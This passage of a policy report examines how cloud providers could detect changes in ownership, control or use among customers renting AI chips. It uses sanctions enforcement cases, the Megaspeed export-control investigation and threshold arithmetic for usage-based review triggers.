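A high threshold, by contrast, can miss influence that investors have negotiated beyond what their percentage shows. Any of those four investors might have a veto over the budget, for example. And if a fifth investor bought 10%, each founder would drop to about 23%, and nobody would own 25%.

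Two sanctions cases show how firms rely on a fixed ownership percentage. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed investments for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions. It had a legal opinion that the investing company wasn't blocked because no sanctioned person owned 50% of it. OFAC rejected that argument and imposed a penalty of about $216 million in June 2025, as Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* recounts. IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, had similar advice and written assurances about the investor, but still paid about $11.5 million to settle.

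These cases are only a partial guide for cloud providers, because senior people at both firms knew from their own dealings that Kerimov was involved, while a cloud provider has usually never met its customer's shareholders. But the cases do show that ownership percentages won't protect a company that knows such a person is involved.

A provider should also be wary when an owner appears to leave. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns about sanctioned people who give up property "on paper only". Jenner & Block lists signs such as a sale to a relative, a price that makes no commercial sense and a transfer close to the date of the sanctions. If a sanctioned shareholder sells 2% to a cousin and ends up with 49%, the provider shouldn't simply remove the warning from its file.

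When the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, it asked whether the 50% threshold was too high. It had chosen that figure partly because exporters already used it for sanctions. Familiarity is also a reasonable argument for using 25% in cloud rules, since banks have used that threshold for years.

The 25% test misses the 45% stake in the Shenzhen example because it counts only individuals, so lowering the threshold wouldn't help. A better rule would have customers report any person or company that reaches 25%, and separately name their ultimate parent. They should also report smaller investors with real power. The provider could identify these investors by asking, "Can any investor block your budget or your choice of chief executive?"

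That question would still catch some harmless venture capital investments, because many funds negotiate vetoes of this kind. The CFIUS exceptions for ordinary investor protections would remove some of these cases. For the rest, the provider could record the investor's name and headquarters, and investigate further only if those details raised a concern. The provider would have to trust customers to read their contracts correctly, and a small company without a lawyer might misread them.

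### Changes without a share sale

Control can also change without any shares changing hands. Many Chinese internet companies used contracts to raise money abroad because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industry. The foreign-listed company owns no shares in the Chinese business but has contracts that give it control and the profits. A cloud customer could sign a similar agreement with a company in any country. If the agreement lets an outsider decide how the customer uses its servers, the provider should verify the customer again in full, as it would after a purchase.

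A headquarters move matters only if it changes the result of a legal test. If Harrow Creek moves from Ohio to Indiana, the provider only needs to update the address. If a customer moves its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore, the export test may no longer apply, which gives the customer a reason to exaggerate the move. The provider should therefore do a full check, including where the senior executives actually work and whether the company still has a parent in China. It should do the same for a move in the other direction.

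A provider can easily miss the sale of a business unit because the seller's own shares don't change hands. Suppose Harrow Creek sells its scan-reading business, and the staff, software and cloud account go to the buyer. The account now has a new customer, and the provider should verify the buyer as it would anyone else who signs up. Sellers often let a buyer keep using their systems for some months after a sale. Harrow Creek may then still pay the bill while the buyer runs the servers, so the provider should identify the buyer when this arrangement starts rather than when it ends. If the unit owns chips that it keeps in the provider's building, the sale itself may need a license, because BIS defines a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user.

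Insolvency can take control away from a company's shareholders while they still own their shares. When a US company goes into Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes charge of its property. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the existing managers usually stay. In either case, the provider only needs to update its records at first, since it can confirm a trustee's appointment from court documents. It should fully re-verify the customer later if someone buys the business or if lenders exchange their debt for a controlling share of it. A foreign lender might end up owning most of Harrow Creek through such an exchange.

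Finally, a login can pass to someone else. When one office manager replaces another, the provider should update the contact details and confirm the change with someone else at the company. If the founders let an outside contractor manage the servers on their instructions, the provider should record the contractor's name. But if the founders sell the login, or let another company use the account for its own work, the provider no longer knows who is running the servers and should carry out a full check immediately. All four tests would show no change, because they measure control of the company, not the account.

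## How can a provider find out that control has changed?

A provider can learn about a change in control from the customer, from public records or from its own account data. Suppose one founder of Harrow Creek Imaging sells her 40% stake in the company to a firm in Toronto on March 1, 2027. Whether and when the provider finds out depends on which of these sources it uses.

### Asking the customer

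The cheapest method is a contract clause that requires the customer to report the change. The lawyers handling the sale know about it on March 1, and an email costs Harrow Creek almost nothing. If the clause sets a ten-day deadline, the provider could learn of the sale by March 11.

Whether anyone sends that email depends on who has read the contract. The office manager who runs the cloud account may be the last to hear about a share sale. When someone buys a whole company, the buyer's lawyers usually search its important contracts for clauses that a change of owner would trigger, which lenders and landlords often require. The lawyers will probably read a negotiated contract for 200 H100s, but not the standard terms that an engineer accepted online. If a founder quietly sells her own shares, perhaps nobody will look at the company's contracts.

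Many contracts already forbid the customer to transfer the agreement without the provider's consent. Under US law, such a clause normally doesn't cover a sale of shares, because Harrow Creek remains the same legal entity. The clause therefore has to name the changes in ownership and control it covers.

A customer that wants to hide a sale will ignore the clause, but the clause still gives the provider grounds to act if it later learns of the sale.

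With yearly certification, the provider asks an officer of every customer company to confirm or correct the list of owners and the name of the parent, even if nothing has changed. If Harrow Creek certifies each January, the provider learns of the March sale ten months late.

Yearly certification lets the provider see who hasn't answered. A customer concealing a sale has to either sign a false statement or miss a deadline, whereas under a duty to notify it looks the same as a customer with nothing to report. If 12% of 10,000 customers didn't reply, roughly as in the British identity checks, the provider would have to follow up with 1,200. At the Bureau of Industry and Security's $39 per case, that would cost about $47,000 a year. Customers would also spend about 2,500 hours a year in total if each took 15 minutes to complete the form.

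### How defense contractors report foreign owners

American companies that work with classified information have a much stricter duty to notify. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, must clear the company as well as its employees, and it checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a form covering foreign shareholders with 5% or more, foreign directors, foreigners who can choose directors, debts to foreign lenders and income from foreign customers.

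After that, the company has to report "changed conditions". These include a change of ownership, new senior managers, a new name or address, and any material change to its answers on the form. Every cleared company must have a security officer, who usually files the report.

A cleared contractor has to notify the agency of a proposed foreign takeover when negotiations begin. If Harrow Creek were a cleared contractor and the Toronto firm wanted to buy all of it, the notice would name the buyer, describe the type of deal and include a plan to limit the buyer's influence. For a small investor that can't appoint a director, a board resolution excluding the investor from classified work may be enough. For a majority owner, the plan may transfer the power to vote its shares to American citizens approved by the government.

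If the deal closes without an acceptable plan, the agency can invalidate the company's clearance. The company can usually continue its current classified work but can't take on more. A contractor that depends on such work therefore has a strong reason to report early.

Even so, some changes go unreported. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a contractor that had hired a foreign national as its president without reporting it. The Pentagon found out nine months after the hire.

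A cloud provider could copy much of this for its largest customers. It could require each one to name a person responsible for reporting changes, and ask about directors and lenders as well as shareholders. Early notice would be harder to copy, because companies negotiating a sale usually promise to keep the talks secret. Telling a government agency is also safer than telling Amazon or Microsoft, which might want to buy the company themselves. Notice at signing would be a reasonable substitute, since large deals often close weeks or months later. Even these reduced requirements are probably too much for a customer with 20 chips.

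### Company registers

How much a register helps depends on where the company is registered. In Ohio, it would never show the founder's sale, because ordinary corporations there file neither a list of shareholders nor an annual report. A British company has 14 days to tell Companies House about a new owner with more than 25%, and anyone can search the register for free. In Singapore, a transfer of shares in a private company takes effect only when the registrar updates the electronic list of shareholders, so that list should be current to the day. An extract costs a few dollars.

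Most registers show only the next owner up. If that owner is a holding company, the provider has to look in another register, perhaps in a country that keeps ownership records closed. The European Union's ownership registers became harder to use in November 2022, when its Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to the general public.

The United States came close to having a national register of owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required an estimated 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, and to report most changes within 30 days. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name their American owners.

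This affected cloud providers less than one might expect, because they never had access to the database. FinCEN could share the information with government agencies and, if the customer agreed, with banks. A provider could only have asked a customer for a copy of its filing. Still, a company that had just reported a new owner to FinCEN would have had the owner's name and documents ready. Harrow Creek has no such reporting routine today.

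### Sanctions and export lists

The US government publishes a combined list of restricted parties for free, and software can compare it with a provider's customer records every night. This check finds only companies and people that a government has already listed, so it won't reveal that the Toronto firm has bought 40% of Harrow Creek.

Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, names seven US lists that an analyst might have to search, and warns that confirming a company is based in the US doesn't remove the risk. A provider will get more out of these lists if it also searches for each customer's parent, owners and former names, but it first needs to learn those names from another source.

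### News, databases and the provider's own records

News works well for large public deals. In the earlier example of a Shanghai company buying Harrow Creek's listed parent, Maumee Health, Maumee would have to disclose the signed agreement within four business days, and its shareholders would normally vote before the deal closed. The provider could learn of the deal months in advance from an inexpensive news alert, as long as its file connected Harrow Creek to Maumee. A founder's private sale would probably never make the news.

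Commercial databases and patient research can reveal more. The Wire China looked at Changkuai, a new Nvidia partner in Beijing whose website displays a government registration number. The number belongs to Hygon, a chip company that has been on the US Entity List since 2019. The match is a good lead, but it doesn't prove that Hygon owns Changkuai. Finding it also took someone who knew to look up the number, and a provider can't research every customer this closely.

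A provider can check its own records at almost no cost and without the customer's cooperation. After the Toronto firm buys in, somebody else may start paying Harrow Creek's invoices, the billing country may change to Canada, or new administrators may sign in with email addresses at another company's domain. A sudden jump in chip use may also be a sign, though it is better evidence of a new purpose than of a new owner.

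Most changes of this kind have ordinary explanations, such as a new accounting firm. If 3% of 10,000 customers changed their payer or billing country each year, the provider would have 300 cases to review, which would cost about $11,700 at 20 minutes each. The signs can also come late, because buyers often leave a company's systems alone for months. A careful buyer would keep the same card, administrators and email addresses.

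If Harrow Creek kept quiet, then, its provider would have no reliable way to learn about the founder's sale. In some other places, this kind of information is public. For example, anyone could look up several changes at Megaspeed, a company in Singapore.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips as a cloud service. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted such chips to China, which it denies. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

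*What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) traces the company through its business filings. Megaspeed was set up in 2015 as 7Road International, reportedly as a spin-off from the Chinese video game company 7Road, and was renamed Megaspeed International in March 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023, now owns all of Megaspeed. A Swiftdata director joined Megaspeed's board in November 2023. Alice Huang stepped down as Megaspeed's managing director that same month, after eight months in the post, according to media reports.

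The company's assets then rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. It spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024, so most of the new assets probably came through leases or credit. A supplier had good reason to ask who was providing the credit.

The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official US account. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement promises action against any criminal conduct "that may have occurred"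 and doesn't give the results of the inspection.

Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). On November 23, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule adding it and six other companies in Southeast Asia. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The bureau cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the bureau did not find that any diversion had happened. Sending the companies items covered by US export rules now requires a license, which officials will normally refuse.

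Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement of December 23, 2025, it said the bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all reviewed its operations and that there was no evidence of illegal chip transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (*Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress*, 2026). Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law, but found no basis for prosecuting Alice Huang (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

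The table shows what a supplier could have learned from public records and when.

| Date | What a supplier could have learned | Where | What it showed about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7Road International has become Megaspeed International | Business filings | Nothing by itself |
| October to November 2023 | A new company, Swiftdata, shares a director with Megaspeed | Business filings | A possible new owner |
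| October 2023 or later | Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed | Business filings | A new legal owner, in Singapore |
| Probably mid-2025 | Assets grew about 90-fold during 2024 | Annual accounts | Nothing, but a reason to ask about funding and users |
| October 2025 | Singapore police are investigating, and a US senator has asked the Commerce Department to do so | Police statement and press | Nothing |
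| December 23, 2025 | Megaspeed denies illegal transfers | Company statement | Nothing |
| November 17, 2026 | The US investigation dates from 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025 | US joint statement | Whom US officials regarded as chief executive in June 2025 |
| November 23, 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies are on the Entity List | US rule | Links among the listed companies |

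(The date for the accounts is an estimate. Private companies in Singapore generally have seven months after their financial year ends to file, so accounts for a year ending in December 2024 were due by the end of July 2025. By then Nvidia had already stopped selling.)

The first three rows support event triggers. Megaspeed's name and management changed within about eight months, its new owner was formed in the same period, and the filings would have cost a supplier very little. A supplier that had checked 7Road International in early 2023 and reviewed its customers every five years wouldn't have looked again until 2028. Yearly reviews would have worked nearly as well as triggers, because a review in early 2024 would have come before most of the growth. But it isn't clear when each supplier first dealt with the company, and one that first did so in 2024 needed only a good initial check.

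Ownership checks would not have settled who controlled Megaspeed, though. On paper, after the changes, it had a Singaporean owner and no Chinese parent, and the officers in its filings were Singapore citizens. Control may have moved to Singapore, or someone not named in the filings may have kept it. The US statement calls Alice Huang the chief executive at the time of her interview in June 2025, about 19 months after she reportedly stopped being managing director. Both accounts can be true, since a chief executive doesn't have to be a director, but a supplier that relied on the list of officers could have missed the person in charge.

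The US investigation is also about where the chips went, and ownership is poor evidence of that. Whether its owner is Singaporean or Chinese, a company could ship its chips to China or keep them all in Malaysia. To trace the chips, investigators need serial numbers, site visits and a list of the people using the machines. The census that Megaspeed commissioned could help if the law firm publishes its methods and results, although Megaspeed is paying for it.

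A New York Times analysis of trade records found that Megaspeed provides cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). Renting chips remotely to Chinese companies was probably lawful before the November 2026 rule. A complete list of Megaspeed's shareholders would not have revealed this business, so a supplier would have had to ask who Megaspeed's customers and their parent companies were.

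The blacklisting had an effect within a day. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, leases 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. That could power more than 10,000 H100s, at least 13 times what the export rule treats as significant. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said that DayOne began telling its lenders on November 24 that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix.

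DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States, so it had a strong reason to act fast once Speedmatrix was blacklisted. By then, the Singapore police investigation had been public for about 13 months. DayOne may have questioned its tenant privately during that time, but there's no public evidence either way. Still, a landlord that waits for a blacklisting has to end a very large lease in a hurry, when it could have asked about ownership and users much earlier with little effort.

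### Chip buyers in California

Two days after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, according to ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the findings. RiCloud became an official Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college, but this doesn't show who controls RiCloud today.

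Nvidia didn't answer CBS's questions about its background checks. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. The findings don't suggest that RiCloud has changed hands, so the example mainly supports asking about a customer's parent company at sign-up. Since Yuxing is a listed company, a supplier could probably have confirmed the answer from its public filings.

The other company, Aivres, is based in California and used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the US blacklisted several Inspur companies in China in March 2023. Aivres isn't on the list, so a search for its current name returns no match. The listing changed the risk of supplying Aivres, whether or not its ownership changed. To recognize that risk, a supplier had to notice that the government had listed the parent's group and remember the customer's old name. The suspended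 Affiliates Rule wouldn't have helped, because it covers only foreign companies.

Aivres builds servers with Nvidia chips. According to the New York Times analysis, it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and its customers there included Megaspeed. The sales were not necessarily illegal. In an earlier Wall Street Journal investigation of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more advanced line, export lawyers said the arrangement complied with US rules, as PC Gamer reported. Aivres did not respond to the Journal. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the government was pushing companies "to do their own due diligence" after the Trump administration declined to enforce a rule that would have let officials examine chip buyers.

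CBS also found a customer that did change. Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small whisky importer in Taiwan, made a profit of $609,000 in 2025. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips from RiCloud for $120 million, nearly 200 times that profit. Yuxing's chairman also became Agencia's chairman. Agencia said its move into data centers was part of a review of opportunities outside whisky, and did not respond to CBS.

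A question about 25% shareholders might not have revealed the shared chairman, since he could hold the post without owning any shares. The defense contractors' form includes a question about directors who also serve foreign companies. A cloud provider could ask its largest customers the same question, and ask again whenever one announces a new chairman or line of business.

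## When should a jump in accelerator use trigger a review?

A provider may never learn that a customer's shares have changed hands, but it always knows how many chips the customer rents because it bills for them. Chip use is therefore a convenient trigger for a review, although it is weak evidence about ownership. Most jumps have ordinary causes, so a badly chosen trigger would keep staff busy reviewing customers that have simply grown.

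### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Providers already collect most of the data they would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes this data, drawing on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies. Billing records show which machines a customer ordered and for how many hours, and they are hard for the customer to falsify because the provider keeps them. Providers also measure the machines' power draw and the traffic between them to keep the equipment working properly. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers design their services so that they normally can't inspect the customer's code, data or models.

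A provider also knows each account's quota (the most chips it may run at once), any request to raise the quota, and whether the customer pays by the hour or has reserved machines for months.

How a customer's machines are connected and used can hint at their purpose, and the provider could notice these patterns without opening the customer's data. Training one large model needs many chips on fast connections in one place. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate and to exchange little data with the internet. A service that reads scans for hospitals would receive images all day and probably go quieter at night.

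Spending is the least useful of these measures because prices change. The median on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A customer renting the same 200 chips at that price would have been spending about 25% more per hour by the end of 2025.

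### The first proposals

Microsoft called for customer checks on large AI computing in 2023, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how such checks could work. A provider would track each customer's total computing over time and would have to identify the customer and its beneficial owners before that total reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to act.

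They also wanted the provider to keep monitoring customers afterwards, and to reconsider any customer that bought more computing than its stated project should need or whose use didn't fit its stated purpose. Their example was a customer that seems to be training a model after saying it would only run finished ones.

Their threshold was meant for the largest AI developers, and other customers would take a long time to reach it. Researchers commonly estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If Harrow Creek ran 800 H100s at a third of their peak speed, it would reach the first warning in about 14 months and the threshold in more than two years. The limit in the November 2026 export rule is based on the speed of the chips rather than the total operations they have performed, so 800 H100s would exceed it on the first day.

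Heim and colleagues recommended tracking both the speed and the total. One reason is that a threshold applied to each account separately is weaker when a customer spreads use over several accounts or providers.

They also described a fuller procedure in which the provider lists the machines powerful enough to need oversight. Any customer who wants to use them must pass an identity check and declare the intended use. Software then compares actual use with the declaration, and staff look into unclear cases. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting a customer to the government. A provider that only telephones the customer can tolerate more mistakes.

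### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

The export rule's limit applies to a data center's combined service to certain Chinese-owned and similar companies, but a provider could use the same limit to trigger reviews of single accounts. The provider would have to convert the limit from total processing performance (TPP) into a number of chips. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

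An H100 or H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A US rule, now rescinded, allowed many countries 790,000,000 TPP of chips. The law firm Perkins Coie equated this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, or about 15,800 TPP per chip.

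It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 60,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists Rubin, Nvidia's current generation, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running finished models. Nvidia's published totals for a 40,000-chip data center match both speeds. There seems to be no published TPP rating to show which speed counts.

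| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin, using its training speed | 140,000 | 86 |
| Rubin, using its speed for finished models | 200,000 | 61 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. A customer with one rack would have 10.1 million or 14.4 million TPP, depending on which speed is used, and only the higher figure exceeds the limit.

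TPP also exaggerates the difference between generations. A GB300 has 3.8 times the TPP of an H100 but only 2.5 times the computing power on 8-bit numbers, which IFP described in late 2025 as the leading format for training. A customer with 201 GB300s therefore passes the limit with about a third less 8-bit computing power than one with 758 H100s.

An ordinary upgrade can look like a jump for the same reason. At the rental prices IFP collected, 14 servers with B300 chips cost about as much as 25 servers with H200s. A customer that switched from the H200s to the B300s would go from 200 chips to 112, but its TPP would nearly double and its 8-bit speed would rise by about a quarter. A provider counting chips would see a cut, while one counting TPP might open a review. Providers should probably use TPP where the law does, and use 8-bit speed to compare a customer's current use with its past use.

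Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because customers would either stay far below their threshold or go far above it. That is plausible for training on the scale of GPT-4, but much less so for a limit that one or two racks of current chips can reach. A limit fixed in TPP will also cover more ordinary companies with each new generation of chips.

### Three triggers for Harrow Creek

Harrow Creek has told its provider that it uses about 200 H100s to read medical scans. It now wants 800, which would raise its computing capacity from about 3.2 million TPP to 12.7 million.

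An absolute trigger of 12,000,000 TPP requires a review of the company's request, but would not have if the company had asked for 750 chips, which come to just under 11.9 million TPP. Early warnings at 50% and 80% of that threshold, borrowed from Egan and Heim, would come at 379 and 607 chips. An absolute trigger is easy to explain and audit, but a customer crosses it only once, so a company that already rents 2,000 chips could go to 8,000 without setting it off again.

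A relative trigger compares a customer's use with its own past use. If the provider reviews any customer whose use more than doubles, it would review Harrow Creek at 401 chips. The rule needs a minimum size, perhaps 100 chips, or the provider would also have to review a student who went from two chips to five.

The customer's level of use at its last review is a better baseline than its level three months earlier, because the provider checked the use at the last review. If Harrow Creek grew by 20% a month from the 200 chips it had at its last review, it would pass double that number in the fourth month and 800 chips in the eighth. Yet it would never have more than 1.73 times as many chips as three months earlier.

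New customers have no past use to compare against. The Taiwanese whisky importer that agreed to lease 300 B300 servers would have had about 130 million TPP, nearly eleven times the limit. An absolute trigger would have caught that order, and so would checking the company's line of business.

The third kind of trigger is use that doesn't match the customer's declared purpose. It can catch a change even when the number of chips stays the same, but only if the declaration is specific. "AI development" would fit almost any use. Harrow Creek could instead declare that it reads scans around the clock, retrains its own scan model for two weeks each quarter, and lets no outside firm use the machines.

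| What Harrow Creek does | Above 12,000,000 TPP | More than double the last reviewed level | Mismatch with declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to 800 chips to read scans for new hospitals | Yes | Yes | In scale only |
| Goes to 800 chips to train a general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goes to 700 chips to read scans for new hospitals | No | Yes | In scale only |
| Keeps 200 chips but trains a general-purpose model | No | No | Yes |
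| Keeps 200 chips but rents 120 to outside firms at night | No | No | Possibly, if idle chips become busy |

If the founders sold their login to another company that also read scans on 200 chips, none of the three would notice.

A relative trigger with a minimum size is probably the best default. The absolute limit is worth adding where a legal duty depends on it. Checking for mismatches takes more work, so a provider might reserve it for its largest customers.

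### Can software recognize training?

Software can now detect some mismatches. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips report, such as power, temperature and memory in use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including model training, finished models answering questions, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. On ordinary work, thirty seconds of readings were enough for their software to recognize 98.9% of training runs, while it mistook 3.06% of other runs for training.

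*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test that needs no readings from the chip. The researchers put a probe on the power supply of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from running finished models and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where an inspector trusts neither the computer nor the chip. Both methods seem more useful to an outside inspector than to a provider, which controls its own machines.

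These results are good, but they would be harder to get in a cloud. Training made up about 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs. Suppose 5,000 customers have declared that they never train models, but 50 of them do. With the same error rates, the software would correctly flag 49 of them and wrongly flag 151 others, so about a quarter of the alerts would be right. If it reassessed every customer every 30 seconds, wrong alerts would accumulate within hours, so a provider should wait for a pattern that lasts a day or so. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider could also set the software to flag only the clearest cases, though it would then miss some training.

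A correct alert shows only that somebody is training a model, which is legal and common. Harrow Creek might have started retraining its scan software more often and forgotten to update its declaration, but the provider still has to ask about the increase.

### Asking before the chips are running

The best time to ask is when a customer requests a higher quota or a new reserved contract, because the customer then has a reason to answer promptly. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the provider can hold back the extra 600 chips while the original 200 keep processing scans. Once all 800 are running, a review could interrupt work that hospitals depend on. For a data center covered by the export rule, the review might also come after the operator already needed a license.

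Large orders usually give the provider some warning. Egan and Heim pointed out that customers who want thousands of chips normally negotiate with a sales team, because chips are scarce and have to be located close together. IFP's 2026 report quotes Nvidia executives saying that even the company's older chips were sold out in the cloud. If a customer has to wait for machines anyway, the provider can check who owns it during the wait without delaying the order.

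At $4 an hour each, 600 chips bring in $57,600 a day, so if the machines are ready, a two-day delay would cost the provider about $115,000 in rent. The company check used in earlier examples costs only $200. The provider should therefore start the check on the day the request arrives and keep it short. It should ask the same questions as in a routine refresh, plus who is paying for the new chips.

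Unused quota can let a customer bypass this arrangement. If the provider raised Harrow Creek's limit to 1,000 chips years ago for a project that fell through, the company could go from 200 to 800 overnight without requesting anything. A provider could let unused quota lapse after six months, so that the customer would have to request it again. It should also apply the trigger to actual use, to catch jumps within quota it granted before the rule existed.

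### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts that rent accelerators, and the customers behind 20 of them have let an undisclosed user take over. In a year, a broad trigger catches 80% of these 20 but flags 5% of the other accounts, while a narrow trigger catches 60% and flags 0.5%. These rates are invented because providers don't seem to publish how often their alerts are correct.

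| Trigger | Undisclosed users caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (80% detection, 5% false alarms) | 16 | 499 | 515 | 3% |
| Narrow (60% detection, 0.5% false alarms) | 12 | 50 | 62 | 19% |

The broad trigger catches most of the undisclosed users, but 97% of its flags are wrong because innocent accounts outnumber them by about 500 to one. Reducing false alarms improves the share of correct flags far more than better detection would, because even catching all 20 undisclosed users would raise that share only to about 4%.

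The broad trigger may still be the better choice in some cases. It finds four more undisclosed users but requires 453 more reviews. At $200 each, those reviews cost $90,600, or about $22,700 for each extra user found. That falls to around $4,400 if an employee first spends 20 minutes on each case, at the $39 used earlier, and can dismiss nearly all the innocent ones. Paying $4,400 is cheap for an account with 1,000 chips but expensive for one with 20. A provider could use the broad trigger for its 300 largest customers and the narrow one for the rest, which would add only about 13 false alarms a year to the narrow trigger's 50.

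Anyone proposing a trigger should say whether its false-alarm rate is monthly or yearly. If the broad trigger flagged 5% of innocent accounts every month instead of every year, it would produce almost 6,000 false alarms a year.

Banks have had similar numbers. In 2017, 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed roughly 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports.

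The comparison is rough. A report records a suspicion, not a proven crime, one report can combine several alerts, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The trade group also wanted lighter rules. But the 4% ratio is close to the broad trigger's 3%, and it comes from institutions that can see their customers' payments and have had decades of practice. A cloud provider shouldn't expect its first trigger to do much better.

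### What usually explains a jump

A funding round is one of the most common reasons for a start-up to rent more chips. It also changes the company's ownership, so a jump in use may be worth reviewing even when the growth is innocent. If Harrow Creek quadruples the number of chips it rents a month after raising money, the provider should ask who invested. It may learn of a new 28% shareholder that the company forgot to report.

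After a product launch, accelerator use rises with outside traffic, follows the waking hours of the customer's users, and often falls again after the first weeks. The provider can usually confirm the launch from the customer's website in a few minutes. A company that moves its work from another cloud provider will also appear to have grown suddenly, although its total use hasn't changed. An old invoice from the other provider would confirm this.

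For any of these customers, the provider can record the explanation and set a new baseline. If Harrow Creek shows that it has signed contracts with 30 more hospitals, 800 chips becomes its normal level, and the next relative alarm comes above 1,600. Without a new baseline, the same launch would set off the alarm every month.

A stolen login needs a faster response. Thieves often use cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and they have reason to run as many chips as the quota allows before somebody notices. Running 600 extra chips would add $57,600 a day to Harrow Creek's bill. The company's owners, parent and declared purpose would be unchanged, so a full review of its ownership would waste time while the bill grew. The provider should first call someone it already knows at the company, on a number from the old file, because the thief may be reading the account's email.

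## What should happen when an existing customer cannot be verified?

A provider can decline to open an account for a new applicant it can't verify, but refusing an existing customer shuts down live systems and may also lock the customer out of its own data.

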